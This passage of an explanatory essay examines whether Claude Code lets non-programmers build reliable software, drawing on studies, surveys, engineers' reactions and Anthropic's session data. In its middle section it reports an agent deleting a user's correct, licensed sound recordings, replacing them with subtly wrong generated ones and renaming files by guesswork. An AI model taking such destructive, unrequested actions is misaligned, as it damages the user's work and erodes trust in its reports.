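The claims also suggest that Claude Code makes software more affordable, at least compared with hiring a programmer. The savings are less clear for simple products such as websites. Platformer reported that Newton canceled a Squarespace website that cost almost $200 a year and published its replacement for free. But Claude's cheapest plan with Claude Code costs $240 a year, so someone who kept it only to maintain a website would pay more than Newton paid Squarespace. In the Platformer interview, Newton also asked Cherny about Google executive James Manyika's concern that the people who get the most from AI are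 already among the highest earners. Cherny pointed to access programs and the hackathon winners, but neither shows who can afford regular use.

Nothing in the January coverage showed that control of the tools had spread. Anthropic sets the price, the usage limits and the terms. Scientific American reported that Anthropic sent a takedown notice to a developer who had reverse-engineered Claude Code, and cut off OpenAI under terms that forbid customers to build a competing product. Users can switch to OpenAI's Codex or Google's Antigravity, which Newton thought would work about as well, but large companies control those tools too.

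Sloan came to value "sovereignty," or control over the finished tool, above everything else about home-cooked apps, because no company can redesign them or fill them with ads. Owners have less of this control when a tool needs an AI model to run. A wallpaper calculator that does arithmetic in a web browser would keep working after its owner canceled her subscription. Newton's archive would stop answering questions if he canceled his, because Claude reads the old columns each time he asks. Shipper's app also calls an Anthropic model whenever someone uses its main features, and each call costs money.

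The wallpaper seller saves time and Anthropic collects a subscription fee, but the January articles offered little evidence about how the larger gains would be divided. Seger quoted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who said it would be a failure if most of AI's value went to "a handful of companies in the West Coast." Anthropic is one of those companies, and Cherny told Nolan that it focused on business customers.

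### Earlier promises of programming for everyone

Computer makers and US government users designed the programming language COBOL in 1959, with commands that look like English, such as ADD TAX TO PRICE GIVING TOTAL. Supporters hoped it would let managers read programs and more people write them. COBOL became a standard language for business, but programs still had to define every piece of data and spell out every step, and professional programmers did that work.

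Spreadsheets got much further. Scientific American compared Claude Code to the arrival of Excel in 1985, although VisiCalc had put the electronic spreadsheet on personal computers in 1979. Millions of people who would never call themselves programmers now write formulas. Litt and colleagues credit a "gentle slope" that lets a beginner change one number, later adjust a formula, and eventually build a whole model without leaving the program. But a spreadsheet is a poor starting point for something like Hindes's laundry sorter, which has to recognize clothes through a camera.

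HyperCard, a Macintosh program from the 1980s, let people link cards of text and pictures before they moved on to its scripting language. No-code builders such as Airtable also let users do a lot before they need any code. Website builders hid the code too. Newton used Microsoft FrontPage in 1998 and then Dreamweaver, moved to Tumblr in 2007, and later struggled with Squarespace's "rigid templates." These products work well until the user wants something their makers did not plan for. Litt and colleagues called the next step, from changing settings to full programming, a "cliff," a word they borrowed from a 1990 research paper.

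Optimists think an agent removes the point where a project suddenly becomes too hard for a non-programmer. It writes ordinary code, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of features, and the user can keep giving instructions in plain language however complicated the project becomes. It can also help when something breaks. Béchard said in Scientific American that with earlier AI tools, including Windsurf and Replit, he often got stuck on problems that a better coder could easily have solved. He said Claude Code fixed each problem he described to it.

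Instructions in plain language can be misunderstood. A chief executive who led engineers told Newton that he had "programmed" in English for years by telling his staff what to build, and that something usually got lost in translation. An agent makes such misunderstandings easier to correct because the user sees a first version in minutes, but the user still has to notice what is wrong with it.

Claude Code also cannot give people control of software that belongs to someone else. Litt and colleagues compared AI coding in a world of closed apps to bringing a talented sous chef to a food court, where customers can only order from the menu. The small-business owners in Ford's essay could build an order tracker, but the doctor he describes would need the hospital's permission and access to the software to rewrite its record system.

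## The case that a working program is not yet finished software

Most of the optimists' stories end when the program runs, which sceptics say is the easy part. A demonstration only has to work on its maker's computer when the maker uses it as intended, but software that other people rely on has to keep working when strangers do things the maker never imagined, and someone has to repair it when it breaks. Axios made part of this argument in its January warning about prototypes. Sceptics also argue that a person who can't read code has no good way to tell a demonstration from software that others can rely on.

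### A booking page for a swimming club

Suppose the volunteer who runs a children's swimming club asks Claude Code for a booking page. Parents enter a child's name, date of birth and medical conditions, then choose a class with 12 places. The volunteer makes a few test bookings on her laptop, sees them appear in a list and sends the link to 200 families.

Two parents then try to book the last place at the same moment. For each request, the program checks how many places are left and then saves the booking. Both checks show one place free before the program has saved either booking, so 13 children turn up. Programmers call this a race condition. The volunteer was unlikely to find it by testing one booking at a time. The usual fix is a lock, which makes the second request wait until the first has finished. A pause before saving doesn't reliably help, because the program can still save both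 bookings after the pause.

The medical notes are a worse problem. Each parent sees only their own child's details, but the server might be sending every family's records to every browser and relying on the page to hide the rest. The page would look the same as a safe version, but anyone who knows how to open the browser's developer tools could read all the records.

Even a correct page can break later. The club sends confirmations through an email company, and a year later that company changes the format it accepts. Bookings still appear in the list, but the emails stop, and nobody notices until parents complain. The volunteer asks the agent to fix the problem, but the page now holds real bookings that a bad fix could destroy. A professional would back up the bookings and test the fix on a copy first. The volunteer can ask the agent to do both, but only if she knows to ask or the agent suggests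 it.

More testing helps less than she might expect. If a fault affects one booking in 500, 20 trial bookings have a 96 percent chance of missing it, while 1,000 real bookings have an 86 percent chance of hitting it. A programmer might spot the fault by reading the code, but the volunteer has to rely on what she sees and what the agent tells her. In *What building with AI changed about how I work* (2026), the software engineer Roland Leth warned that an agent's report is "a claim and not a result".

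### What skilled programmers did with the tools of 2025

The claim that programming skill still matters rests largely on two studies. For the first, *Vibe coding: programming through conversation with artificial intelligence*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) searched YouTube and Twitch in March and April 2025 for recordings of people vibe coding. They picked five of 35 videos, about eight and a half hours in all, in which programmers explained their thinking as they worked on realistic projects. The projects included a chat application for asking questions about code and a tool to help international students apply for jobs.

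The programmers wrote less code than usual, but Sarkar and Drosos concluded that their expertise was "not replaced but rather redirected" into guiding the AI and judging its output. One developer, faced with a blank screen, opened the browser's error console and identified the error at once. The same developer also noticed that the app was trying to connect to the wrong database and knew which settings file to edit. Another accepted a large batch of changes within two seconds after seeing at a glance that they were right. A beginner can accept changes just as quickly but can't judge them at a glance.

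The second study, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025), covered August to October 2025. The researchers watched 13 professionals work with coding agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. Everyone in both groups had at least three years' experience. Survey respondents rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6, but the researchers had recruited them from people active on AI projects, who were likely to be enthusiasts.

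The 13 developers Huang and colleagues observed still kept close control of their agents. Nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. In the survey, 33 people described agents as suitable for small, simple tasks and one disagreed. For complex tasks, three described them as suitable and 16 as unsuitable. Five thought agents could produce code that needed no checking or changes, while 23 thought they could not. One of the observed developers said agents let people "who don't know what they're doing" make something that seems to work but is "kind of a nightmare to maintain."

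Both studies show that skilled people use their skill, but neither shows that non-programmers fail without it. Sarkar and Drosos had planned to compare programmers with non-programmers but dropped the comparison because none of their videos featured a non-programmer, and Huang and colleagues deliberately studied only experienced developers. One survey result even supports the optimists' case. Fifteen respondents thought agents unsuitable for business rules and other work that requires domain knowledge, and only two thought them suitable, but the wallpaper seller has that kind of knowledge.

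Both studies also collected their data before Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that agents had improved since and might need less line-by-line review, but they expected production software to still need human supervision.

### "Vulnerable developers"

Another 2025 study, *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues), did include people without training. It analyzed 20 videos, seven of which showed coding sessions, and two of those seven coders were not professional programmers. One of the two spent nearly five hours on a web project with Claude Code and never opened a file. Of this person's 79 prompts, 43 contained error messages pasted straight back to the AI. Like the swimming club's page, the project had a race condition, and the coder suggested adding delays where a programmer would have used a lock.

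The other untrained coder pasted errors into only five of 21 prompts while making a phone app, so the first coder may not be typical. But some gaps in knowledge are hard for a beginner to notice. In another video that Chou and colleagues studied, a newcomer said, "I thought I was making an [mobile] app, apparently, this is a website."

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, called such people "vulnerable developers," who can build a product but can't debug it. A beginner gets an app working quickly and then meets an error they don't understand. They paste it back to the AI, accept the next fix without knowing what it changed, and repeat. By then customers or colleagues may depend on the app, so its maker has taken on a professional's responsibilities without the knowledge to meet them. An app can seem to work while exposing customers' records for months, with no failure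 to warn its owner. Inside companies, the practice adds to "shadow IT," software that employees build without the technical department's oversight.

Fawzy and colleagues based the warning on 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 online sources, mostly blogs, forums and media articles. Of the 132 accounts that described what the experience was like, 64 percent were about quick success and 11 percent were about projects that broke down or were abandoned. Because these are shares of published accounts rather than of people, they can't show how many vulnerable developers there are.

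The evidence on long-term costs remains thin. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources published up to September 2026. Most of the comparable sources reported faster work at first and maintenance costs later. The reviewers rated the evidence for both effects as weak because some sources reported the opposite.

### The timer that took two days

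In September 2026, Allan Paterson, a blogger and self-described non-programmer, found that building a usable app took longer than a YouTube video had led viewers to expect. According to the video, a complete beginner could make something real with Claude Code in one afternoon. Its presenter built a 25-minute focus timer from a single sentence in a few minutes. Eight days after the video appeared, Paterson started building a timer to record his fasts, to replace a phone app that had just renewed automatically for £68. The work took "the best part of two days," with breaks, he wrote in *I Built It Instead* (2026).

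Much of the extra work came from getting the app off his computer. He wanted an iPhone app, but building one requires a Mac, which he didn't own, so he settled for a website that sits on the phone's home screen. To host it, he had to find the login for an old account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and let Claude Code install another tool. To save records of his fasts to Microsoft's OneDrive, he had to register the app with Microsoft, which took about 20 minutes. He then learned that Microsoft would keep this kind of app signed in for only 24 hours. None of these steps was hard, but the video had not prepared him for any of them.

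The comparison is a little unfair to the video, because Paterson's app did much more than count down 25 minutes. It was recording and uploading fasts by 9:30 on the first evening, about six hours after Claude Code began building. Someone who makes several apps also does most of the setup only once. Paterson spent part of the second day on a mood journal, which took only 75 minutes, and he gave much of the credit for that speed to the accounts and tools he had already set up.

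Programmers use the term "happy path" for the case in which the user presses Start, presses Stop and everything works. Paterson wrote that beginners build and test for that case, while most of the engineering goes into everything else that can happen. A fast from 8 p.m. to noon normally lasts 16 hours, but it lasts 17 on the night the clocks go back. About five weeks later, a simple timer would have put the wrong length in a spreadsheet that his cardiologist reads.

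But Claude Code itself thought of the clock change, stored the times in a form that avoided the error, and ran a test for that night. When Paterson couldn't see a new button, it worked out that his phone was combining the new page with old code, and fixed that. The agent supplied engineering knowledge that its user lacked, which is what the optimists say it can do. Paterson had a second Claude, in an ordinary chat window, supervise the one doing the building because, as he put it, "you don't let the contractor sign off on their own job." A second opinion is useful, but two similar models may overlook the same things.

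Agents can also do damage while they work. Over Christmas 2025, the journalist Kelsey Piper used Claude Code with Opus 4.5 to make a phonics game for older children who can't yet read. In The Argument's *I can't stop yelling at Claude Code*, she wrote that it felt like magic 99 percent of the time and was "absolutely maddening" the rest. The agent deleted correct recordings of English sounds, which she had permission to use, and replaced them with AI-generated ones, all subtly wrong. Later it thought it had mislabeled some sound files and renamed them based on their sizes, because it could not tell the sounds apart. It also recorded 72 missions with every right answer in one voice and the wrong answers in others, so a child could have won without reading anything.

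Piper's 99 percent refers to the work the agent completed, but the failures took up far more than 1 percent of her time. She had studied programming at university, though anyone who knew how phonics works and listened carefully could have caught these mistakes. Listening would not have revealed a fault in how the game stored pupils' records.

### Software that never needs to be finished

Optimists can accept almost all of this and reply that it has little to do with what most newcomers want. The swimming club needs locks and backups because 200 families depend on its page, but Hindes can sort the laundry by hand if his program fails. Moffatt (2026), in *Itches I Have Scratched (November 2026)*, lists similar small tools he made with Claude Code, including a recipe collection and a way to find out when he last ran past a particular spot. A doctoral student in a spring 2026 workshop series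 at the CUNY AI Lab built a patchwork timer, Frankentimer, for a writing group that can use an ordinary clock if it breaks.

Some engineers agree. *grounded take on agentic coding* was positive about the tools and allowed that people with little experience might manage prototypes and throwaway apps, but argued that production systems needed engineering knowledge more than ever. Personal tools can still disappoint. Digital Humanities Now's *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) quoted the well-known developer Armin Ronacher, who spent two months building tools with Claude and then hardly used many of them, or found that they did not work as he had thought, which wasted his time but harmed nobody else.

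This reply works for the laundry sorter, but the number of users is a poor guide to how much care a program needs. Paterson's timer has one user, but a doctor reads its output. A tool can also gain users after it is built. The wallpaper seller made her calculator to save herself time, but it becomes a business system once decorators order from it, even though nothing on the screen changes.

The optimists' other reply is that the models have improved. Leth's attempts to build whole projects with AI kept failing until 2025, but by August 2026 he had released two apps made with it. In *What changed my mind about building with AI* (2026), he wasn't sure whether the tools had changed or his earlier tests had been unfair. He also had the experience to judge the results. Paterson's clock change is better evidence, because he could not have caught that error by reading the code.

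Better models weaken the claim that a beginner's program will be full of hidden faults, but they do less to help the beginner tell whether any remain. Jason Snell, who writes about Apple, argued in Six Colors' *Lex authors the apps, but Claude writes the code* (2026) that good software still takes hard work, and the qualities he named were "taste and organization and attention to detail." A non-programmer can have all of these and still not know whether a server is sending out medical notes.

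Parents who book swimming lessons through a commercial website can't read its code either, but the company behind it employs people who can, and it has to answer for mistakes. The volunteer could get some of that protection by paying a programmer to check her page before she sends out the link. One newcomer in Chou and colleagues' study consulted professional developers to look for security problems. A few hours of review should cost much less than commissioning the whole page, so the volunteer would keep most of the saving the optimists promise.

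## How professional engineers reacted

Professional programmers were also trying Claude Code on their own work that winter. For *Developers say AI coding tools work—and that's precisely what worries them*, an Ars Technica reporter asked several professional developers on the social network Bluesky how they felt about AI coding tools. Those who replied, a small and self-selected group, largely agreed that the tools worked but disagreed about whether that was good news. Some engineers had mixed feelings. In *Programming in 2026*, Montalenti (2026) wrote of "excitement, dread, and the coming wave." A draft of the essay drew more than 40 comments from programming colleagues.

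### The first weeks

Andrew Duca, the chief executive of Awaken Tax, has been coding since middle school. "It's amazing, and it's also scary," he told Olson. He said he had spent his whole life developing a skill that was "literally one-shotted by Claude Code," meaning that the tool got it right on the first try. Duca thought Claude Code made him five times more productive, and he dropped a plan to hire more software engineers. His skill as a programmer had lost value, but as an employer he had saved several salaries, a benefit that the engineers he would have hired don't share.

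Malte Ubl, Vercel's chief technology officer, sounded happier. It took him a week to finish a complex project that he said would have taken about a year without AI. He spent 10 hours a day of his vacation building software, and compared the rush from each run to playing a Las Vegas slot machine. Both men were estimating how long the work would have taken without AI, so their figures are better evidence of their excitement than of how much faster they worked.

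The most widely read reaction was an early January post by Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google who works on the programming interface for its Gemini models. She wrote that her team had been trying since the previous year to build distributed agent orchestrators, systems that coordinate many AI agents. She gave Claude Code a description of the problem, and "it generated what we built last year in an hour." According to Platformer, the post had more than 8 million views within days.

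Many readers took this to mean that an hour of Claude Code had replaced a year of work by Google engineers. Dogan corrected them on January 4, in posts that The Decoder added to its original story, *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026). Google had built several versions over the year, and none was a clear winner. Her weekend project was "a toy version" and not production grade. An agent could produce something like it in an hour when someone prompted it with the best ideas that had survived. She wrote that it takes years to learn which ideas last, but that rebuilding from that knowledge had become "totally trivial."

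So the hour did not include most of the year's work, which was finding out what to build. But her prompt was only three paragraphs long, and Claude Code made some good design recommendations that she had not asked for in any depth. In the posts that Willison reproduced, she advised skeptics to test agents in a field where they were already experts so that they could judge the results, advice that a beginner cannot follow.

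Andrej Karpathy, who coined "vibe coding," feared that he lacked a new skill, whereas Duca feared that an old one no longer counted for much. In a post from the holidays, reprinted in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026), he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He thought he could be "10X more powerful" if he combined the new tools properly, and he wrote that failing to do so felt like a "skill issue," gamers' slang for blaming the player rather than the game. In *Back to the starting line*, the programmer Manrubia (2025) asked "Behind whom?" and reasoned that if one of the most influential people in AI felt behind, everyone was starting again together.

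In October 2025, Karpathy said AI agents "just don't work." He still wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand in November, but in December he left about 80 percent to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He admitted that telling a model in words what to write "hurts the ego a bit," but he could hardly imagine going back. He also warned that the models made mistakes like those of a hasty junior developer, and that anyone whose code mattered should "watch them like a hawk."

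### What they feared losing

Some of the unease was about money. In *What do coders do after AI?*, the technologist and writer Dash (2026) expected employers' cuts to devastate the larger and quieter of two groups of programmers, those who took up coding as a stable, well-paid career. Josh Comeau, who sells programming courses, said in July that his newest was on track to sell about a third as many copies as usual. In remarks that Willison quoted, he blamed this partly on people's uncertainty about whether developer jobs would exist in a few months, and partly on AI models that could tutor them instead.

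The programmers in Dash's other group started coding as children and still code on nights and weekends. They may keep their jobs but lose what they valued in them, whether their standing or the pleasure of the work. Jeremy Scheff's "obituary for programming," which Willison excerpted in October, is mostly about standing. Scheff wrote that programmers got to solve puzzles for a living, and that even simple puzzles paid well "because regular people just couldn't do it!" Customers had to accept the programmers' timetable and their view of what was possible. Of the losses engineers described, the loss of standing follows most directly from democratization, because that standing depends on other people being unable to program.

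The developer David Abram still saw worth in the craft. He wrote in March that the hardest parts of the job "were never about typing out code" but about understanding systems, tracking down baffling faults and deciding what should exist. Engineers who see the craft as Abram does have lost less than Scheff has, and Dogan's clarification supports their view.

The loss of enjoyment is harder to dispute. An Apple engineer told Clive Thompson of the New York Times Magazine that programming by hand could be "fun and fulfilling and engaging," and that having the computer do it "strips you of that." The programmer Les Orchard, whom Willison also quoted, thought AI had exposed an old division between "craft-lovers" and "make-it-go people," which nobody could see while both groups did the same work side by side. *The AI-Native Developer* (Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2026) combined large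 surveys with interviews and found that many developers felt their work had become less meaningful.

### Answering for code nobody has read

In January, a senior engineer in Silicon Valley wrote to Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work. The engineer had been a skeptic until he tried Claude Code, and he guessed that a task that used to take him a week now took two days. By August he had written again, and Newport reported in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that features the engineer had made with Claude Code had crashed his company's product twice. His boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. The code had looked reasonable but contained "hard-to-spot bugs." He knew he should review it carefully, but reading someone else's code is slow, and he found the step easy to skip when everyone was trying to go faster. He has gone back to writing most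 of his code by hand.

One of Newport's readers, who had recently moved back from managing engineers to writing software, used Claude to fix a nasty bug in an unfamiliar part of a project. Claude produced the fix at once. The reader then checked it for several days, and it passed a strict review by colleagues, but a week later the reader could barely explain it to a manager.

These are two anonymous accounts, but they complicate the sceptics' view that being able to read code protects a professional. Reading takes time that an employer may not allow, and an engineer may catch the bugs without understanding much of the program. The engineer still has to answer for the result. In an essay that Willison quoted, Kyle Kingsbury predicted that companies would employ some people as "meat shields" who take responsibility for what an AI system does under their supervision.

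### Fading skills

Karpathy said that his ability to write code by hand was slowly atrophying. Developers who used AI at work described the same problem in 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, and one said "it's making me dumber for sure." The site interviewed people anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or feared retaliation, and it also drew on discussions on Reddit and Hacker News. That method was likely to find people with a grievance and couldn't measure whether anyone's skills had declined.

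Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave software engineers a task that used an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. Engineers with an AI assistant finished slightly faster than those without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a quiz about the library afterwards, the engineers with AI scored 17 percent lower, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging. Those who asked the AI questions generally did better than those who only had it write code.

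The experiment tested how well people learn something new, so it provides little evidence about whether veterans forget what they already know. Its results are more worrying for beginners. A junior engineer who commented on Newport's post had won a good reputation by using AI to build quick prototypes, but was struggling to get a higher-level job elsewhere and called the problem "never-skilling."

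### Less drudgery, bigger projects

Dash thought coders felt differently about AI from writers and artists because it takes the drudgery out of coding. In the arts, he told Thompson, it takes the soulful part and leaves the drudgery. Some programmers had reached that view well before the holidays. Armin Ronacher regretted two months of building tools he hardly used, but he was still enthusiastic about the method. In *A Year Of Vibes*, Ronacher (2025) recalled that by June 2025 he was using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off."

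Karpathy saw less benefit in speed than in being able to take on projects that had not been worth the effort before, and to work on code he would once have lacked the knowledge to touch. Paul Ford, the former consultant who priced his own website at $25,000, had been finishing side projects that had sat in folders for a decade or longer. This is the optimists' argument about software that never had a budget, but here the person with the unmet need is a programmer. Ford said that the people he loved hated the technology, and that he was "annoyingly excited" anyway.

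Enthusiasts and disappointed users were often working on different kinds of program. One of Newport's commenters had used Claude Code since the start of the year to build many things, most of them greenfield projects, which start from nothing. Some brought in real revenue, and he was "having a lot of fun." He also had one AI model review another's work. Another commenter had loved the tool on a project of his own, then used it on his employer's complicated software for reinsurance contracts. His largest change worked for the one case he had in mind and broke all the others. A greenfield project has no existing code that the agent could misinterpret. This also helps non-programmers, because nearly everything they make is greenfield, although they lose this advantage if they want to change the program a year later.

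### How widely engineers shared these feelings

Newport had surveyed more than 300 software developers over the winter, and reported that most had shifted from writing code to instructing agents. He published no percentages or questionnaire. At least some participants had written in to him, including the reinsurance programmer, who said that his enthusiastic message dated from "the honeymoon phase." The survey is fair evidence that working habits had changed well beyond a few famous programmers, but it cannot show what share of the profession had changed or how they felt about it by summer.

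Thompson interviewed more than 70 developers for his March 2026 article. They came from companies including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, and he also spoke to well-known independent figures such as Dash and Simon Willison. In *Coding After Coders*, a post about the article, Willison (2026) described them as generally optimistic. Some of that optimism rested on the Jevons paradox, the idea that cheaper software could increase demand for it. Interviews on this scale are a good way to learn people's reasons, but a journalist chose whom to interview, and several of the companies sell AI. The Apple engineer who missed the fun of programming asked Thompson not to name him because he feared trouble for criticizing his employer's embrace of AI. Willison thought this suggested that companies may be suppressing an unknown number of similar opinions.

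Larger surveys appeared in the second half of the year. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries for its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Of the 14,428 people who answered a question about using AI tools in their work, 62 percent were favorable and about 22 percent unfavorable. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reported that 71 percent of daily AI users were favorable. The company presented the results as growing approval, but Tech Brew (2025) had reported 70 percent favorable in 2024 and 60 percent in 2025. Overall opinion had therefore hardly moved in the year when, by Karpathy's account, the tools began to work.

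Given several options, 48 percent of developers said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 7 percent said they trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Beginners often can't easily verify a program.

Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) found developers more divided. The survey ran from July 5 to September 5 and had 5,463 respondents. Its published counts show 50 percent positive about AI and 39 percent negative, though its written summary gives 49 and 42. Its question was about AI in general, while Stack Overflow's was about AI tools at work, and a developer can like Claude Code but dislike AI's effect on the world. On a separate question that did not mention AI, about 26 percent thought they were likely to have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control, and half thought it unlikely.

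About two thirds of those who answered a question about their mental state reported less motivation or interest in their work, and 60 percent reported growing cynicism. Those shares may be too high, because the published list of answers has no "none of these" option and people who felt fine may have skipped the question. Devographics had not asked it before, so there are no 2025 results to show whether the mood had worsened.

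Neither survey used a random sample. Our World in Data notes that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see its questionnaire, and people who now take their questions to an AI model may visit the site less. Still, the two surveys used different questions and recruited respondents differently, and in both, more people approved of AI than disapproved, though a large minority disliked it. These results roughly match the mixture of awe and dread in the January articles.

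### Amateurs and employers

Few of these engineers objected to non-programmers building software. A developer with 20 years' experience, who took part in the survey by Huang and colleagues, vowed never to go back to coding by hand. In a comment reprinted in PPC Land's *Why expert developers refuse to vibe with AI coding tools*, the same developer called agents "great for a non-technical person to create a demo," but warned that anything close to production needed a lot of supervision. Scheff regretted that ordinary people no longer needed programmers, but did not blame them in the passage Willison quoted. One of the plainest expressions of guilt in January came from an amateur, Casey Newton, who felt great about his new website and "terrible for professional website builders."

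Engineers had more to complain about when amateur work reached them through their jobs. Scientific American cited researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who noted that engineers were helping co-workers with their incomplete vibe-coded software. Some open-source projects, which share their code publicly and rely on outside contributors, also reported more low-quality AI submissions that took up their core developers' time. Dash expected managers to give coding tasks to lower-paid product staff with AI tools. A product manager's app might take work from an engineer, unlike Hindes's laundry sorter, and the employer would decide whether it did.

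Most of the anger was at employers. A designer at a midsized technology company told 404 Media that managers wanted staff to use agents to make broad changes to its code, and that there was "no way to evaluate whether that much code is well-written or secure." Executives described the same practice with pride. Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) reported that Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-chief executive, told investors in February that the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December. He said engineers could use their phones to tell Claude to fix a bug during their commute, then release the fix before they reached the office.

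Multitudes, a New Zealand company that helps businesses track software engineering, studied more than 500 developers in 2025. Scientific American reported that they completed 27 percent more packages of code but submitted about 20 percent more work outside their usual hours. The study did not prove that AI caused either change. In interviews, developers said they felt extra pressure to get more done, and the company's chief executive thought businesses had come to expect it.

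Although Dash was one of the harshest critics of technology employers, he urged programmers who still cared about the craft to build independent projects with AI coding tools, so that billionaires would not be the only ones to benefit from cheap code.

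## Do people without programming training get what they set out to build?

Success stories and engineers' opinions cannot show how often people fail. The best count so far comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), by Zoe Hitzig and five co-authors, examined about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes the holiday surge. People in other occupations succeeded almost as often as people with software jobs, but this is weaker evidence about complete beginners than it seems.

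### How Anthropic judged a session

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, to answer a set of questions about each transcript, and they saw only totals for groups of users.

Suppose a lawyer asks Claude Code for a script that finds contracts with a missing clause. The model infers her occupation from her file names, the documents she mentions and her vocabulary, then assigns it to one of 23 groups defined by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The researchers told the model not to treat coding as a sign of a coding job, so she counts as a lawyer even if the whole session is about software. The model left the occupation blank for about 30 percent of sessions because nothing in them pointed to one.

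The model also rates how much she seems to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It bases this rating on how precise her directions are, what she asks Claude to check, and whether she corrects Claude more often than it corrects her.

Finally, it classifies her session as a success, a partial success or a failure. A "verified success" also requires hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, code saved to the project's history, or a message from her confirming that the script works. If she gets a working script and closes the window without comment, her session can count as a success but not a verified one. The researchers left out the roughly 8 percent of sessions that had no clear goal.

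### Software workers and everyone else

In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other occupations. These rates look low because verified success is a strict standard. Software workers reached at least partial success 89 percent of the time, and others 88 percent. Across all sessions, including those spent on planning or writing documents, the verified success rate was about 30 percent for software workers and 26 percent for others.

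Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of software workers, and managers did slightly better. The researchers thought managers might be good at directing an agent, or might just be more likely to tell Claude when they had what they wanted.

The five-point gap is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Engineers routinely run tests and save their code to a project history, and both count as evidence of success. A shopkeeper with an equally good program may do neither, which would make the measured gap wider than the real one. But saying "that works" also counts as evidence, and a shopkeeper might say it about a booking page that exposes every customer's records, which would make the measured gap too narrow.

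Both groups improved over the seven months, but the gap between them stayed the same. If better models mainly helped people who could not fix a failing build themselves, the gap would be expected to narrow. The surge may have brought in less experienced users whose failures offset the gains, but the published figures don't follow individuals over time, so it's impossible to tell from them.

Software workers were the largest group, followed by business and finance, arts and media, management, and the sciences. Management, sales and law grew fastest. Anthropic sorted people by job and did not measure whether they could code. Many scientists and financial analysts write code at work, so people outside the software occupations are not necessarily non-programmers.

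The study's figures on who made the decisions are more encouraging for people who can't program. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which programming language to use. Those averages include professionals, and if engineers also leave most of the execution to Claude, being unable to program matters less than it used to.

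### Who counts as a novice

Success varied much more with expertise than with occupation.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, in sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned, in sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

"Novice" here means someone who shows little knowledge of the task, whatever they know about programming, so the result doesn't show that people who can't code succeed half as often as people who can. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python. She counts as an expert at her task because she tells Claude exactly which rules a script must follow when it reconciles accounts, and she notices when it mishandles an unusual case at the end of the month. A senior engineer asking a first question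 about Rust, another programming language, counts as a novice at Rust despite years of writing code.

People outside software reached verified success in 26 percent of sessions, compared with 15 percent for novices, so most of them were probably closer to the accountant than to a novice at the task.

People who knew the task also got more work from Claude with each instruction. A typical novice's prompt led Claude to take about five actions and write 600 words, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Most of the improvement in success came between the novice and intermediate levels, so the wallpaper seller already has the working knowledge of her trade that she would need, and deeper mastery would add little.

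A session "hit trouble" if it contained clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Stack Overflow's *A new worst coder has entered the chat* (2026) describes a session like this. Its writer, who couldn't code, spent about 45 minutes pasting error messages into Bolt, another AI tool for building apps. Bolt explained what it had fixed, but the writer couldn't understand the explanations.

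Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned only if it failed and produced no code. The 19 percent therefore excludes people who gave up with broken code. The comparison may also be too favorable to novices, because experts in trouble were usually working on harder problems.

The researchers compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, so experts did not score higher just by choosing easier work. A more basic problem is that the same model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. When a session goes smoothly, Claude is less likely to correct the user, so the user may look more expert. This could account for some of the difference in the table.

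### What the sessions leave out

Anthropic could see how a session ended but not what happened to the program afterward. Armin Ronacher's tools might well have counted as successes, although he hardly used many of them. The data also cover only people who started a session, so they omit anyone who gave up while installing Claude Code or never tried it.

A less obvious gap is the 30 percent of sessions with no inferred occupation. A lawyer's contracts reveal her job, but the photographs of children's clothes in Hindes's laundry sorter don't reveal his. Household projects like his, which the January articles celebrated, are probably overrepresented in that 30 percent. If so, the occupational comparison mostly describes people building things for work.

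The model could also have put some people in the wrong group. A programmer at a law firm may also work with contracts, and any programmers the model mistook for lawyers would raise the score of the other occupations. Anthropic reported that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on a majority of sessions, which leaves room for many mistakes. It had no human ratings to check the classifiers against, because long technical sessions are hard for people to judge.

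The 15 percent rate is also per session, not per project. A project that fails in one session can succeed in a later one, so the rate does not mean that 15 percent of novices' projects succeed. The sample contains fewer than two sessions per person on average, while Paterson's fasting timer took most of two days.

### A hackathon and a school-trips app

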